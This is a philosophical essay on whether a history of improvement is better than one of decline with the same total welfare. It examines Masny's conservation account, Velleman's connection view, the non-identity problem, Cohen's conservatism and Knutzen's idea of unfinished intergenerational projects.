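Velleman's explanation gives Masny's preferred answer in both cases, because neither the mayflies nor the people with improving vegetables learn from earlier generations or complete their work. The explanation has difficulty with a different pair of histories. In Found Equality, people start out very unequal but gradually become more equal, because they happen to discover resources that mainly benefit the worst off. In Lost Equality, people start out as equals but neglect their equal relations, which slowly break down. In both histories, people either don't notice the change because it is too gradual, or notice it but aren't affected by it.

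Neither history contains more lessons learned or more efforts rewarded than the other, yet Masny thinks Found Equality is better.

| Case | Later goods count for more | An improving pattern is good | Lessons and successful efforts matter | Masny's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayflies | Improving history better | Improving history better | Equal | Equal |
| Food | Improving history better | Improving history better | Equal | Equal |
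| Equality | Found better | Found better | Equal | Found better |

As the last row of the table shows, Slote and Kamm get the equality case right. But the case isn't a clean test, because the two histories differ in cause as well as direction: luck produces equality in one, and neglect destroys it in the other. A fairer comparison would replace the neglect with bad luck, such as a change of climate that destroys the resources that equality depended on. Anyone who still prefers Found Equality then has a reason to accept Kamm's explanation. If the preference disappears, it was a response to the neglect, and neglecting something valuable is a relation between events. Masny's own theory, on which decline is bad when people fail to keep valuable things, also explains the preference by the neglect. The case therefore counts against Velleman's particular examples of connections, but not against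 the connection view in general.

Velleman could add neglect to his list. Masny objects that the list would then lack a common principle to explain why some sequences of events matter and others don't. For example, if someone stubs a toe and enjoys a kale salad the next day, the salad doesn't cancel the pain. Kauppinen offers such a principle, that events matter when they contribute to deserved success in valuable goals. But nobody in Found Equality was trying to bring equality about, so this principle doesn't explain why that history is better. Masny concludes that Velleman's approach must either leave out the equality case or give up the unity that Kauppinen's principle provides.

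This dilemma is less serious than it looks. Masny's own list of goods doesn't rest on a single principle either, and someone who accepts several basic goods could also accept several basic relations between events. A unified theory would be preferable, but the relations could matter without one.

### Lessons from other people's suffering

Velleman thinks that learning from a misfortune can cancel its harm in the life of the person who suffered it. Masny finds this much less plausible when somebody else learns from it. People have learned about the experience of oppression and the power of collective action from centuries of discrimination by race and sex, but it doesn't follow that what the victims suffered no longer counts.

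This objection succeeds against the claim that later lessons cancel earlier suffering, but a defender of the connection view can make a weaker claim. Two histories could have the same levels of welfare throughout, but in one people create fair institutions because they understand what went wrong before, while in the other they arrive at equally fair institutions by accident. Someone could think the first history is better in one respect without thinking the victims' suffering was any less bad.

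It also matters who learned and whose efforts brought about the change. In *Looking back, looking forward*, Huber describes a dispute about the abolition of slavery. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats abolition as a case of moral learning, in which Quakers and later the abolitionist movement exposed the biased arguments that supported slavery. Robin Celikates objects that this neglects the resistance of enslaved people, who undermined the institution instead of persuading its supporters. Huber considers the historical evidence inconclusive. If Celikates is right, however, the most important connection is between enslaved people's resistance and the freedom of those who came after them, rather than between their suffering and what other people learned from it.

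### Who pays and who benefits

A person who struggles through a hard youth and succeeds at fifty gets to enjoy the success they struggled for. When one generation struggles and a later one succeeds, the hardship and the benefit fall to different people. Masny notes an objection by the philosopher O'Brien that a life clearly has a subject but a history doesn't, so it is hard to see why the narrative structure of a history should have any value.

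Velleman's own theory makes this objection harder to answer. He bases the value of a good life story on people's interest in their lives as wholes, an interest he thinks a cow lacks. Humanity is more like the cow in this respect. Individual people can think about the whole of human history, but humanity has no mind of its own to do so.

One reply is that groups can be subjects too. Nations sign treaties, pay off debts and apologise for things that their former governments did. If a people can keep a promise it made a century ago, perhaps it can also succeed at something it failed to do a century ago. This makes sense of collective success, but not of how later success could compensate for earlier suffering. Individuals, not the nation, go hungry in a famine, so the nation's later prosperity doesn't compensate those who starved.

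### Whether improvement is unfair to earlier generations

Immanuel Kant believed that the human race had always been progressing and would continue to do so. But in his 1784 essay on universal history, he found it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones, as if laying the foundations of a building in which only the last generations will have the good fortune to live. He thought this was unavoidable for a species that continues while its members die before they can fully develop their capacities.

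The nineteenth-century Russian writer Alexander Herzen made the same point as a complaint. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls reports Herzen's remark that human development involves a kind of "chronological unfairness", because those who live later profit from their predecessors' work without making the same sacrifices. Rawls finds such feelings natural but misplaced. Economic benefits can pass only from earlier people to later ones. Nobody can change that, so he thinks it is neither just nor unjust, though the way institutions respond to it can be either.

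The levels alone don't show that Improvement is unfair to the people who come first. Ana has 2 and Cara has 8 in both histories, so the gap between them is the same. If inequality between lives is unfair, Decline is just as unfair as Improvement, and a history in which all three people have 5 is fairer than either. Whether Ana has a complaint depends on why she has only 2. If earthquakes caused it, she was unlucky. If she could have had more but freely gave some up for her descendants, she was generous. If a government took some from her for their sake, she may have been wronged. The fairness of an improving history therefore depends on how people came to have what they have, which makes it a historical matter in Nozick's sense.

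The case for forcing Ana to contribute can look strong if we consider only the total across generations. Suppose that if nobody saves, all three generations live at level 4, for a total of 12. If Ana's generation saves 2, the levels become 2, 5 and 8, for a total of 15. This would be a sensible investment for one person living through all three periods, who would lose 2 at the start and gain 5 later, but Ana loses 2 and gains nothing. Rawls criticises utilitarianism for taking a principle of choice that suits a single person and applying it to a whole society, and he warns that it could require heavy sacrifices from poor generations to benefit much richer ones.

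He instead asks what rate of saving people would agree to if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. He thinks they would agree to save enough to establish just institutions and keep them going, and would require no further net saving after that. Early generations therefore still owe something to later ones, but they don't have to make their descendants ever richer.

If improvement itself had value, Ana would be under more pressure. If the half-point bonus for each point of rise also applied to histories, the saving history would score 18 instead of 15, while the flat one would remain at 12. Masny makes a related objection to Kamm's explanation. Someone could create a pattern of improvement merely by making an early generation worse off, without benefiting anyone later, and it is hard to believe that a pattern produced that way has any value. Fletcher's objection about horrible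 childhoods is similar, but there the person who had the childhood at least gets the supposedly better life, whereas in Masny's case nobody does.

The complaint on Ana's behalf is weaker if she has purposes of her own. Most people who build houses, clear fields or raise children aren't working only for a distant future, and many are glad that their descendants will be better off. Kant's description of earlier generations is much more disturbing if their lives contained little except toil than if they lived well and also left something behind.

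### Whether later happiness can redeem earlier suffering

Brentano hoped that the future would make up for the evils of the past. Dewalque explains that Brentano believed a perfect God creates the world continuously, so that it will eventually exceed any finite degree of perfection. Brentano also held that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. He argued that isolation is a fiction, and that something may look bad in isolation but is not bad as part of the whole.

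Katkov rejected this reasoning. Suppose one world contains one person whose existence is entirely good and another whose existence is entirely bad, while a second world contains two people whose lives each include some bad but more good. Katkov thought it would be wrong to prefer the first world, because one person's good can't outweigh another's bad, so it matters how good and bad are divided within each individual. This is probably also why he limited the good of progression to individual existence, since only within a single existence can the later good belong to the one who suffered earlier.

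Katkov thought that a being whose existence was bad on balance would make the whole world unworthy of existence, however much good the rest of it contained. By that standard, a world with billions of happy people would be unworthy of existence if it also contained one life slightly worse than nothing. The more modest claim that happiness elsewhere doesn't cancel a person's suffering is easier to accept, and it doesn't imply that the suffering outweighs everything else.

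In Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov takes a position close to Katkov's. He tells his brother Alyosha about adults who tortured small children, and says that no future harmony would be worth the tears of one such child. He refuses to let his own sufferings serve as manure for somebody else's happiness. He says that a mother whose child was killed may forgive the killer for her own suffering, but has no right to forgive him for the child's.

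Ivan's refusal doesn't depend entirely on the victims being absent. The harmony he imagines comes at the end of time, when the dead have risen and the victim embraces the murderer, so the child would be there to receive whatever compensation God could offer. Ivan therefore denies both that other people's happiness can redeem the child's suffering and that the child's own later happiness can. The second denial applies to a single life as well as to a history, and is much harder to defend, because people sometimes say that later events made their own terrible years worthwhile, and they are better placed to judge than anyone else.

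Neither denial shows that Decline is at least as good as Improvement. Both histories contain the same suffering, so if a child is tortured at the beginning of one, a child is tortured at the end of the other. Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would agree to build a happy world on one child's torment, and Alyosha says he wouldn't. Ivan is asking whether improvement can justify suffering. Someone could agree with both brothers and still think it is better for the suffering to come early if it is going to happen anyway.

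Even so, people who value improvement may be tempted to treat victims' suffering as necessary for it. Huber recalls the philosopher Walter Benjamin's description of an angel of history. The angel faces the past, where it sees a single catastrophe piling up wreckage, while a storm called progress blows it backwards into the future. Huber takes this to mean that history's victims are only stepping stones in this development. He adds that narratives of progress helped to justify imperialism and colonial rule. This misuse doesn't refute the judgment that Improvement is better than Decline, but it is a reason to keep that judgment separate from any claim that the victims' suffering was acceptable.

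### A different past would have contained different people

In reality, the same people could hardly exist in both Improvement and Decline, because any large historical change affects who meets whom and when they conceive children. Parfit called the resulting moral difficulty the non-identity problem. Philosophers usually discuss it in relation to future people, but Kahane's *History and Persons* applies it to the past. Many people alive today would never have been born without the First World War, and almost none would have been born without the Black Death.

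Later generations can't simply thank earlier ones for making them better off than they would otherwise have been, since most of them wouldn't exist without the earlier events. Kahane finds it monstrous to conclude that people who are glad to be alive should be glad about the disasters that led to their birth, because this treats the horrors of the past as collateral damage in producing the present population. He recommends a conditional gladness instead. People can wish that the Holocaust had never happened, even though they would then not have been born, and still be glad that, given that it did happen, they were born.

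Kahane distinguishes two ways of judging the past. We can judge it impersonally, by how much value each possible history contains, whoever lives in it, or from a person-centred perspective, by how things could have gone better for the people who actually lived. Suppose that the actual people had a wellbeing level of 1, that the same people could have been at 7, and that an earlier change would have led to different people at 12. The history with different people is better impersonally, but the one with the same people at 7 is better from the person-centred perspective, because nobody can wish for people's own sake that they had never existed.

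Taken alone, the impersonal perspective leads to strange conclusions. An earlier improvement can often prevent later disasters too, so the best realistic history probably diverged from the actual one very early. The victims whose fate people first regretted would never have existed in that history, and human beings might not have either, if a gentler intelligent species could have evolved instead. Kahane objects that this perspective treats people as replaceable containers for value.

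The person-centred perspective has an unexpected effect on Masny's puzzle. Suppose Improvement is the actual history, and in Decline Ana would still have lived in the first generation but different people would have come after her.

| | Improvement | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | Ana, 2 | Ana, 8 |
| Second generation | Ben, 5 | Dan, 5 |
| Third generation | Cara, 8 | Eve, 2 |

Ana is the only person who exists in both histories, and she is better off in Decline. Someone who cares about the people who actually lived therefore has a reason, for Ana's sake, to wish that history had declined. But Ben and Cara would then never have existed, which Kahane regards as a loss, and Eve would have a hard life. Kahane still gives priority to sparing actual people from great evils. He accepts that this may sometimes mean preferring a history in which merely possible people suffer instead,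 which he calls unpleasant but not clearly wrong. His view could therefore favour Decline if Ana's life at level 2 was terrible.

Someone who ignored impersonal value and judged histories only by how they affect particular people would have to be indifferent between a distant future of flourishing and one of misery, because over a long enough period a different course of events means that entirely different people exist. Kahane thinks this indifference is plainly wrong, so he gives some weight to impersonal considerations, especially to avoiding histories in which new people lead miserable lives.

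### Value that belongs to no one

Masny asks which history is impersonally better, not which is better for someone. The absence of a subject matters only if every good has to be good for somebody, and many philosophers deny that. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. An ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful, although the painting gains nothing from being beautiful. Similarly, someone who thinks equality is good in itself can prefer an equal society to an unequal one with the same total welfare, without believing that the society has experiences of its own.

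This answers the part of O'Brien's objection about what kinds of value are possible, but it helps some explanations more than others. Brentano and Kamm can say that a pattern of improvement is good in the way that a beautiful arrangement is, whether or not anyone benefits from it. But they still have to explain why the pattern seems worthless when the generations never meet, or when only the vegetables improve. Velleman's defenders have to give up more, because they can no longer appeal to a person's interest in having a good life. They would have to argue that learning from the past and the success of earlier efforts are good in themselves, even if those who suffered or worked never find out.

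Impersonal value also doesn't settle what anyone may do to produce it. A beautiful painting isn't a reason to take Ana's food, and a better-shaped history might not be one either. Someone could believe that Improvement is better than Decline and still deny that a government may make the first generation poorer to bring Improvement about.

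## The loss of valuable things as what makes decline bad

If Improvement is impersonally better than Decline, although it isn't better for anyone in it, something about one of the two histories must explain why. Masny looks for the explanation in Decline. When a civilisation gets worse, people usually let valuable parts of their culture disappear, such as languages, traditions, works of art and relations of equality, and Masny thinks this is bad in itself. On this conservation account, improvement has no special value of its own.

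### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. People have reason to keep certain valuable things, even when they could replace them with something better.
2. When people fail to keep such things, the failure is bad in itself, apart from its effects.
3. Histories of decline usually contain more of these failures than histories of improvement.

It follows that improvement is typically better than decline, but not always.

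Masny illustrates the first premise with the Golden Gate Bridge. There seems to be a reason to keep it even if engineers could replace it with a more impressive one, whereas nobody has a reason to keep one $10 bill rather than another. Everyone has this reason, including people who will never see the bridge, but a vastly better replacement can outweigh it. Reasons of this kind cover only the features that make a thing valuable, so nobody has to keep the dust on a Picasso. Some valuable things, such as firework displays, aren't meant to last, and trying to preserve them would be a mistake.

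The second premise is meant to connect reasons for action to claims about how good a history is. Temkin and Parfit discuss the idea that a world is worse in one respect if people deceive each other or break promises, even when no further harm results. Masny extends this idea to destroying or neglecting valuable parts of a culture. Someone could accept the original idea but resist the extension, because breaking a promise wrongs somebody, while letting a language die out may wrong no one. Masny doesn't try to prove either premise independently. The case for them is that together they best explain people's judgments about histories, so it is only as strong as those judgments.

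Masny gives no formula but suggests that the badness of failing to keep something is proportional to its value. A simple version would be:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ − cL

Here L is the total value of the things that people failed to keep, and c determines how much such failures count. The levels already reflect that later generations live without the lost things. The last term adds a penalty for the failure itself, much as someone might count a theft as bad beyond the victim's loss.

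### Cohen's defence of existing value

The first premise comes from G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), which defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen distinguishes valuing a thing as the particular thing it is from valuing it because of one's own relation to it, as people value family heirlooms. He also discusses, more briefly, the idea that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything. The conservation account depends mainly on the claim about particular things, because most of what a civilisation loses has no such personal connection to anyone.

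One of Cohen's examples is a person who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Nebel (2022) explains in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that Cohen thinks this person treats the old statue as a mere container for beauty. The exchange would be a gain if only the amount of beauty in the world mattered, but Cohen thinks that beautiful things matter too.

Nebel agrees that people shouldn't care about valuable things only for the sake of their value, but doubts that this is enough to justify keeping them. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, yet nobody has a reason to prolong it when a more pleasant one could take its place. To raise a different problem, Nebel imagines that All Souls, an Oxford college and one of Cohen's favourite examples, starts hosting kindergarten parties and becomes a Christian rock label. Cohen would surely want the college to undo these changes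 if it could, but a principle that favours existing valuable things gives some reason to keep the college as it now is and none to bring back what it was.

Nebel proposes instead that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, people should preserve it when preservation is good for it. Nothing is good or bad for a pleasure, so the principle doesn't apply to pleasures, and it may not be good for a chalk drawing to last forever. The proposal handles these cases well, but it requires believing that grinding up a sculpture is bad for the sculpture, which many people will find hard to understand.

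Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason to preserve things on people's attachments, which are painful to break. This view is easier to believe, but it gives the conservation account less support. If the reason to keep a tradition is that losing it would hurt, the pain already lowers the welfare levels, and counting the loss separately would count the same harm twice. The change in Lost Equality is also so gradual that it may hurt nobody. Masny says that several versions of conservatism could support the account, but the account needs one on which an unnoticed and painless loss can still be bad.

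### Whether existing things have extra value

The bias could mean that existing things have additional value, or that people should treat them with a certain respect. In a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, Bader (2013) argues that Cohen intends the first reading and that it creates problems.

Suppose a statue has a value of 10, and existing things get a bonus of 2. A sculptor could destroy it and make one with a value of 11. Beforehand, this looks like a loss, because it gives up 12 to gain 11. But once the new statue exists, it gets the bonus too and counts as 13, so people who were right to dread the exchange should now be glad of it. The bonus can also hide mistakes. Suppose the sculptor could instead have made a statue worth 12.5, which would have justified destroying the original. Once the sculptor has wrongly made the one worth 11, it counts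 as 13, so replacing it with the better statue now looks like a loss and the mistake no longer seems to need correcting.

Bader recommends the second reading, on which existing things have a status that people should respect. Masny also formulates the principle as a claim about reasons, and then counts failures to act on those reasons as bad. This handles the statue case. If the new statue gets no bonus but destroying the old one subtracts 2, keeping the original scores 10 and replacing it scores 9. These scores are the same before and after the exchange, because what the sculptor did remains part of the history.

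Bader also asks why the bias should apply only to good things. If there is extra reason to keep what is good, there might be extra reason to get rid of what is bad, even when something slightly worse will replace it. A series of such exchanges could make things steadily worse while each one looked like an improvement. The conservation account avoids this by not penalizing the keeping of bad things, but why good and bad things should be treated differently still needs an explanation.

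### Restored forests and forged paintings

The two statues differ in beauty, but a replacement exactly like the original is a harder case for anyone who thinks particular things matter. In *Faking Nature* (1982), the philosopher Robert Elliot imagines a company that wants to clear sand dunes to mine them for rutile, a mineral, and promises to restore them afterwards. Everyone agrees that the dunes are valuable in themselves. The company argues that the loss will be temporary because it will eventually create something equally valuable. Elliot calls this the restoration thesis, and he rejects it even assuming that no inspection could reveal the mining.

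Elliot compares restoration with art forgery. Someone who has been promised a Vermeer receives a painting that looks like one, then learns that it is an exact replica of a Vermeer that no longer exists. Telling them that the two paintings look the same wouldn't help, because part of what they wanted was a picture that a particular artist painted at a particular stage of his career. Similarly, Elliot thinks people value a wild forest partly because it has grown up without human interference, and a replanted forest lacks that history even if every tree is in the right place. He claims that a landscape's value depends partly on its origins. He doesn't claim that everything natural is good, since diseases are natural, or that a restored forest is worthless.

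Elliot rejects the objection that two things exactly alike must be equally valuable. He says it assumes what it is supposed to show, that only a thing's present features can affect its value. Nozick's example of the thief raises the same issue about property, since a stolen coin looks the same as one received as a gift.

Another reply is that a forgery matters because judging a painting involves judging what the artist was trying to do, and a forest has no artist. Elliot accepts this difference but says that judging a forest also depends on knowing how it came about. He had long admired a stand of mountain ash for its straight, evenly spaced trees, and he valued it less after learning that people had planted it to replace forest lost in a fire. But an expert could have told from the trees' uniform size and spacing that they were planted. The example therefore doesn't show that origins matter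 when nobody could detect a difference, and the claim about perfect restoration rests mainly on the comparison with paintings.

Critics could also say that no wilderness is left to protect, because national parks exist only through human policy. Elliot replies that preventing damage is different from repairing it. A fence around a forest doesn't interrupt the forest's history, whereas felling the trees and planting new ones does.

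People who work on restoration often disagree with the whole comparison. *The Politics of Ecological Restoration* (1996) describes Mark Cowell's view that restoration could give people a lasting relationship with nature as participating gardeners, although Cowell shares some of the critics' worries. The philosopher Eric Katz is more hostile than Elliot and calls restoration a "big lie" that distracts from protecting nature. Hettinger, in *Nature Restoration as a Paradigm for the Human Relationship with Nature*, identifies the practical danger that concerns Elliot. If restored nature were as good as the original, there would be no point in protecting a forest that someone could profitably exploit and then restore. Restoring already damaged land creates this danger only if the prospect of restoration becomes an excuse for further damage.

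Elliot's examples support the conservation account less than they might seem to. They suggest that an original is more valuable than its copy, in which case keeping the original means keeping the better thing. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases this way, by counting historical significance as part of an object's value. The examples also don't show that a loss is worse when people are to blame for it. If lightning destroyed the Vermeer, the replica would be just as disappointing, even though nobody had failed to look after the painting.

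### Mayflies, vegetables and lost equality

The conservation account gives the answers Masny wants in Masny's test cases. The mayfly generations can't pass anything on, so none of them can fail to preserve what an earlier one left. Where only the taste of vegetables changes, people lose pleasures, which no one has a reason to conserve. Lost Equality is worse than Found Equality because later generations neglect the equal relations they inherited.

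The account explains all three cases with one idea, which Masny thinks Velleman's approach can't do. But if drought rather than neglect had ended the equality, the account would rank the two histories as equally good.

### The Industrial Revolution

Improvement can destroy valuable things too. The Industrial Revolution transformed work, politics and daily life, and most people are glad it happened. The conservation account seems to imply they should regret it.

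Masny replies that much of what disappeared, such as feudalism and widespread illiteracy, wasn't worth keeping. Other changes were regrettable, including the destruction of natural environments, the loss of linguistic variety and the erosion of women's and children's rights in the early industrial years. But the benefits can outweigh these losses. Masny cites estimates that the share of the world's population living in extreme poverty has fallen from 83.9% in 1820 to below 10%. Masny adds that people usually have mixed feelings about such revolutions, as one would expect on this account.

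This is a good answer to whether the Industrial Revolution was worth it. It is less helpful for comparing Improvement with Decline, because the two histories contain the same total good. Any reduction in poverty in Improvement is already part of that total, so it can't also make up for whatever Improvement destroyed along the way. The third premise therefore has to be that declining societies lose more through neglect than improving societies destroy by improving. That may be true, but some of the fastest improvements in history replaced almost everything about how people lived, and Masny doesn't try to compare the losses.

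### Plateau and cultural change

Another objection is that the account implies there is nothing good about Improvement. Many people would prefer Improvement (2, 5, 8) to Plateau (5, 5, 5), a history in which things stay moderately good throughout, although the totals are the same and neither history needs to involve any losses.

Masny's reply depends on how a culture survives. Scheffler (2009), in *Immigration and the significance of culture*, criticises attempts to preserve a national culture by preventing it from changing. A culture lasts only if people absorb new experiences and influences, revise some of their practices and abandon others. Preventing this would destroy the culture, so people can reasonably preserve only the opportunity to keep developing what they have inherited.

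Masny applies this to particular parts of a culture. Some things, such as the Mona Lisa, should be kept as they are. But preserving the practice of making art means giving people the chance to try new forms and subjects, rather than copying old paintings. Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, and the campaign against it survives only if people keep looking for better treatments. Such efforts tend to produce improvements, so if nothing improves for many generations, people have probably neglected something. Masny thinks this is why Plateau seems worse.

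On this reply, a lack of progress is a symptom of something bad, not bad in itself. Suppose researchers in Plateau work as hard and as freely as those in Improvement, but their problems turn out to be insoluble. They haven't neglected anything, so the account implies that the two histories are equally good. Masny accepts that Improvement isn't always better than Plateau. The philosopher Jonathan Knutzen objects that conservatism attaches no value to cultural change as such and so gives no reason to object to indefinite stagnation. Masny agrees that this is strictly true, but thinks a culture would very rarely stand still without anyone having neglected anything.

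The reply also makes it harder to say when people have lost something. Latin developed into French, Italian and other languages, and one could say either that it survived in a changed form or that it disappeared. If conservation allows for enough change, almost nothing counts as lost, and the account does little to explain why decline is bad. If conservation requires steady progress, every period of stagnation counts as a failure, and the account becomes a theory of progress. A defender needs a way to distinguish development from loss without relying on whether things got better.

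### Collapse through bad luck

Some civilisations seem to have collapsed for reasons beyond anyone's control. Their fate still looks tragic, even though nobody failed to conserve anything. Masny replies that real collapses usually involve some negligence or conflict, and gives Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, as an example. In this account, which draws on Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, Polynesians settled the island around 800, and their society peaked around 1200 and then declined until at least the eighteenth century. The islanders couldn't control how fast trees grew, but rival groups used large amounts of timber to put up nearly a thousand statues, some weighing as much as 75 tons.

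More recent evidence contradicts much of this. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who probably lived before the disasters of the 1860s. A sharp fall in population leaves traces in the genes of later generations, so the researchers compared these genomes with simulated populations that had gone through collapses of different sizes. The genomes best fitted a small population that grew slowly from the island's settlement until the 1860s, and didn't fit a collapse in the 1600s that left half the population or less. The researchers also dated the arrival of Polynesians to about 1250, later than the supposed peak.

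*Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, a 2021 analysis of radiocarbon dates, supports the same conclusion. It finds that the population grew fairly steadily from first settlement until after Europeans arrived. The dates were too few to show whether changes in climate or forest cover had slowed that growth, but none of the models fitted to them supported an earlier collapse.

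The collapse that certainly happened came later and had other causes. In the 1860s, Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders, and a smallpox epidemic followed. By one estimate, only about 110 people were left.

The genetic results concern population size and can't show what happened to the island's environment or culture. The island lost its trees, although rats that came with the settlers probably contributed. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues note that the shortage of wood for canoes eventually ended long-distance seafaring, a central part of Polynesian culture. A defender of the conservation account could call that a failure to keep something valuable, but only to the extent that people, not rats, were responsible. Carving statues was a valuable tradition too. If it used up the wood for canoes, keeping one tradition helped to end another, and the defender would need to say which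 was worth more.

If the overuse story is wrong, Masny can keep the theory without that example. The account can still condemn the slave raids, because the people who destroy a culture don't have to belong to it. But the example was also meant to show that collapses that look like bad luck usually involve negligence, and that claim would then need other evidence. Masny maintains that improvement isn't better than decline in imaginary cases where luck is the only cause. Readers who disagree can adopt a weaker version, on which failures to conserve are one of several things that make decline bad.

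### What follows from counting only losses

The conservation account treats failure to keep valuable things as bad but doesn't treat success as good. Masny explains this by analogy with promises. Breaking a promise is bad, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them. Likewise, if successful conservation were good in itself, people would have a reason to create valuable things just to look after them.

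On this view, creating something valuable carries a risk. Suppose a generation founds a library that adds 2 to the history's total value before its descendants neglect it, and the penalty for neglecting it is 3. The history would have been better without the library. It is likewise better not to make a promise than to make one and break it, but it is odder to say that a civilisation should avoid creating things its descendants may not look after. A defender could make the penalty so small that it rarely outweighs the good a thing did while it lasted, but decline would then count as less bad.

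On this account, the curve itself also does not matter. In the following table, people's failures count for half the value of what they lose.

| History | Levels | What happens | Sum | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2, 5, 8 | People build on what they inherit | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Neglect | 8, 5, 2 | People neglect traditions worth 6 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Drought | 8, 5, 2 | The same traditions die out despite everyone's efforts | 15 | 0 | 15 |
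| Replacement | 2, 5, 8 | People destroy traditions worth 8 to make way for new ones | 15 | 4 | 11 |

The conservation account gives Neglect and Drought different values even though their curves are identical, so it is a connection view, although Masny thinks it unhelpful to class it with Velleman's. On this account, a rising history can even have less value than a falling one, as Replacement has less than Drought. Masny accepts such reversals, and also that a history can be worse overall even though everyone in it is better off.

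An additive theorist might reply that if neglect is bad in the way that deceit is, perhaps its badness belongs to the period in which it happens. The second period of Neglect would then have a level below 5, and the additive view could also rank Improvement higher because the two histories would no longer contain the same total good. This reply works for someone who smashes a statue in an afternoon, but it is less convincing for slow neglect, because whether people are failing to maintain something depends on what earlier generations left them. Either way, the account bases the preference for Improvement on something bad that the original levels left out, rather than on the goodness of a rising pattern.

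Masny suggests that a similar account might explain why improving lives seem better. Its defender would have to show that people have reason to keep their loving relationships and important projects, that failing to keep them makes people's lives worse, and that such failures are more common in declining lives. Masny finds all three claims plausible but doesn't defend them.

### Compound X

Masny ends with a choice about the future. Humanity discovers Compound X, an irreplaceable resource that could greatly raise living standards everywhere but will eventually run out. People could use most of it now, flourish quickly and then decline, or they could introduce it gradually and aim for steady improvement.

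Suppose three generations would each be at level 2 without the compound, and there is enough of it to add 9 points in total.

| Use of the compound | Points added | Levels | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly now | 6, 3, 0 | 8, 5, 2 | 15 |
| Mostly later | 0, 3, 6 | 2, 5, 8 | 15 |
| Evenly | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 15 |

If the shape of history made no difference, the plans would be equally good. Masny thinks the conservation account favours saving most of the compound for later, because a civilisation that uses it up quickly will be unable to maintain what it has built. The people who use it up are responsible for this, because they know it will run out.

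The account gives a stronger argument against using most of the compound now than for steady improvement. Sharing the compound evenly would also avoid a decline, and the account gives no reason to prefer 2, 5, 8 to 5, 5, 5 unless people in the second history neglect something. The argument against using most of it now also depends on what people use it for. If the first generation spent it all on better food, later generations would lose only pleasures, and the account would give no reason to object.

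Masny compares Compound X with the fossil fuels, fresh water, fertile soil and stable climate that people are using up now. The comparison is imperfect, because people can sometimes find substitutes for a fuel, and early use of a resource may pay for the research that makes it unnecessary. But Masny's account sets a demanding standard, on which each generation should leave later people enough to sustain and develop the valuable parts of their culture, not merely enough to survive or to have lives worth living. A generation that left its descendants comfortable but unable to keep their universities and orchestras going would have left them too little.

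## Projects that pass from one generation to the next

Universities and orchestras need each generation to keep them going, but some projects also need someone to complete them, such as a half-built cathedral or an unsolved scientific problem. A history might therefore be better if later people not only maintain what they inherited but also complete what earlier people began. Philosophers have discussed this idea mainly as a reason for humanity not to die out.

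### Bennett's preference and Knutzen's reasons

In *On maximizing happiness*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1978) argued that the happiness of merely possible people gives nobody a reason to create them. He thought it wrong to create someone who will be miserable, since an actual person will then suffer, but if nobody creates a happy person, no actual person misses out. On this view, the happiness of future generations is no reason to prevent extinction. Bennett still wanted humanity to continue. He found its history an exciting story with long endeavours still incomplete, and thought "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon". He raised the possibility of a duty to finish important business, but called his attitude unprincipled and a matter of personal preference.

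In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) looks for reasons that other people should accept too. People usually explain the badness of extinction by saying that it would prevent a vast amount of happiness. Knutzen thinks this may be part of the truth, but that extinction would also be bad because it would cut short valuable projects already under way.

This differs from wanting a culture to survive. Scheffler's explanation of why extinction is bad is that people are attached to their form of life and want it to last. Some people are attached to projects that aim at progress, but his explanation gives progress no importance. Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going, from progress-value, the value of completing something or getting closer to completing it.

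The conservation account, on which decline is bad because people fail to keep valuable things, also leaves out progress-value. Suppose an asteroid kills everyone just before mathematicians would have solved a problem their predecessors had worked on for centuries. Nobody neglected anything, so there is no failure of the kind the conservation account treats as bad. On Knutzen's account, the unsolved problem makes the history worse, in addition to the deaths and the lost happiness.

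A project counts only if it has a definable goal, or what Knutzen calls a telic structure. Science qualifies because it aims at a systematic understanding of nature. Art has no such goal. Picasso reportedly remarked after visiting the Lascaux cave that artists had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. It may be good for people to go on making art, but they can't complete it. The goal must also be worth reaching, since finishing a worthless project achieves nothing.

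More controversially, Knutzen thinks that only nonmoral goals, such as knowledge, explain why humanity should continue. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent than launching another space probe. But people have to feed the hungry only if there are hungry people, whereas the chance of finding intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason for there to be people at all. Yet moral goals seem able to explain this too. Extinction would end hunger without anyone having solved the problem. If generations have worked to abolish slavery or poverty, their success would be as much an achievement as a theory in physics, and extinction could cut short the work toward either.

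### Meaning without extra welfare

Scientific progress usually makes people better off, so an additive theorist can welcome it. Knutzen argues that it also makes a history collectively meaningful, and that this is a separate value. Even if progress in physics made nobody better off, it would still seem to matter whether future people found a single theory of all physical forces, and we can judge that without knowing how happy they will be.

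A future full of meaningful lives may also lack this kind of meaning. Knutzen imagines that in a million years culture can't develop any further. People still have friends, make art and contemplate the quantum world, so their lives are meaningful, but humanity as a whole is no longer making progress.

Welfare and meaning can conflict. Suppose one future lasts ten periods at welfare level 5 and achieves little, while another lasts six periods at the same level and fulfils humanity's cultural potential. The first contains 50 units of welfare and the second 30. Knutzen thinks this is a real choice between more welfare and more meaning, but doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other, so we can't use the account to determine which future is better.

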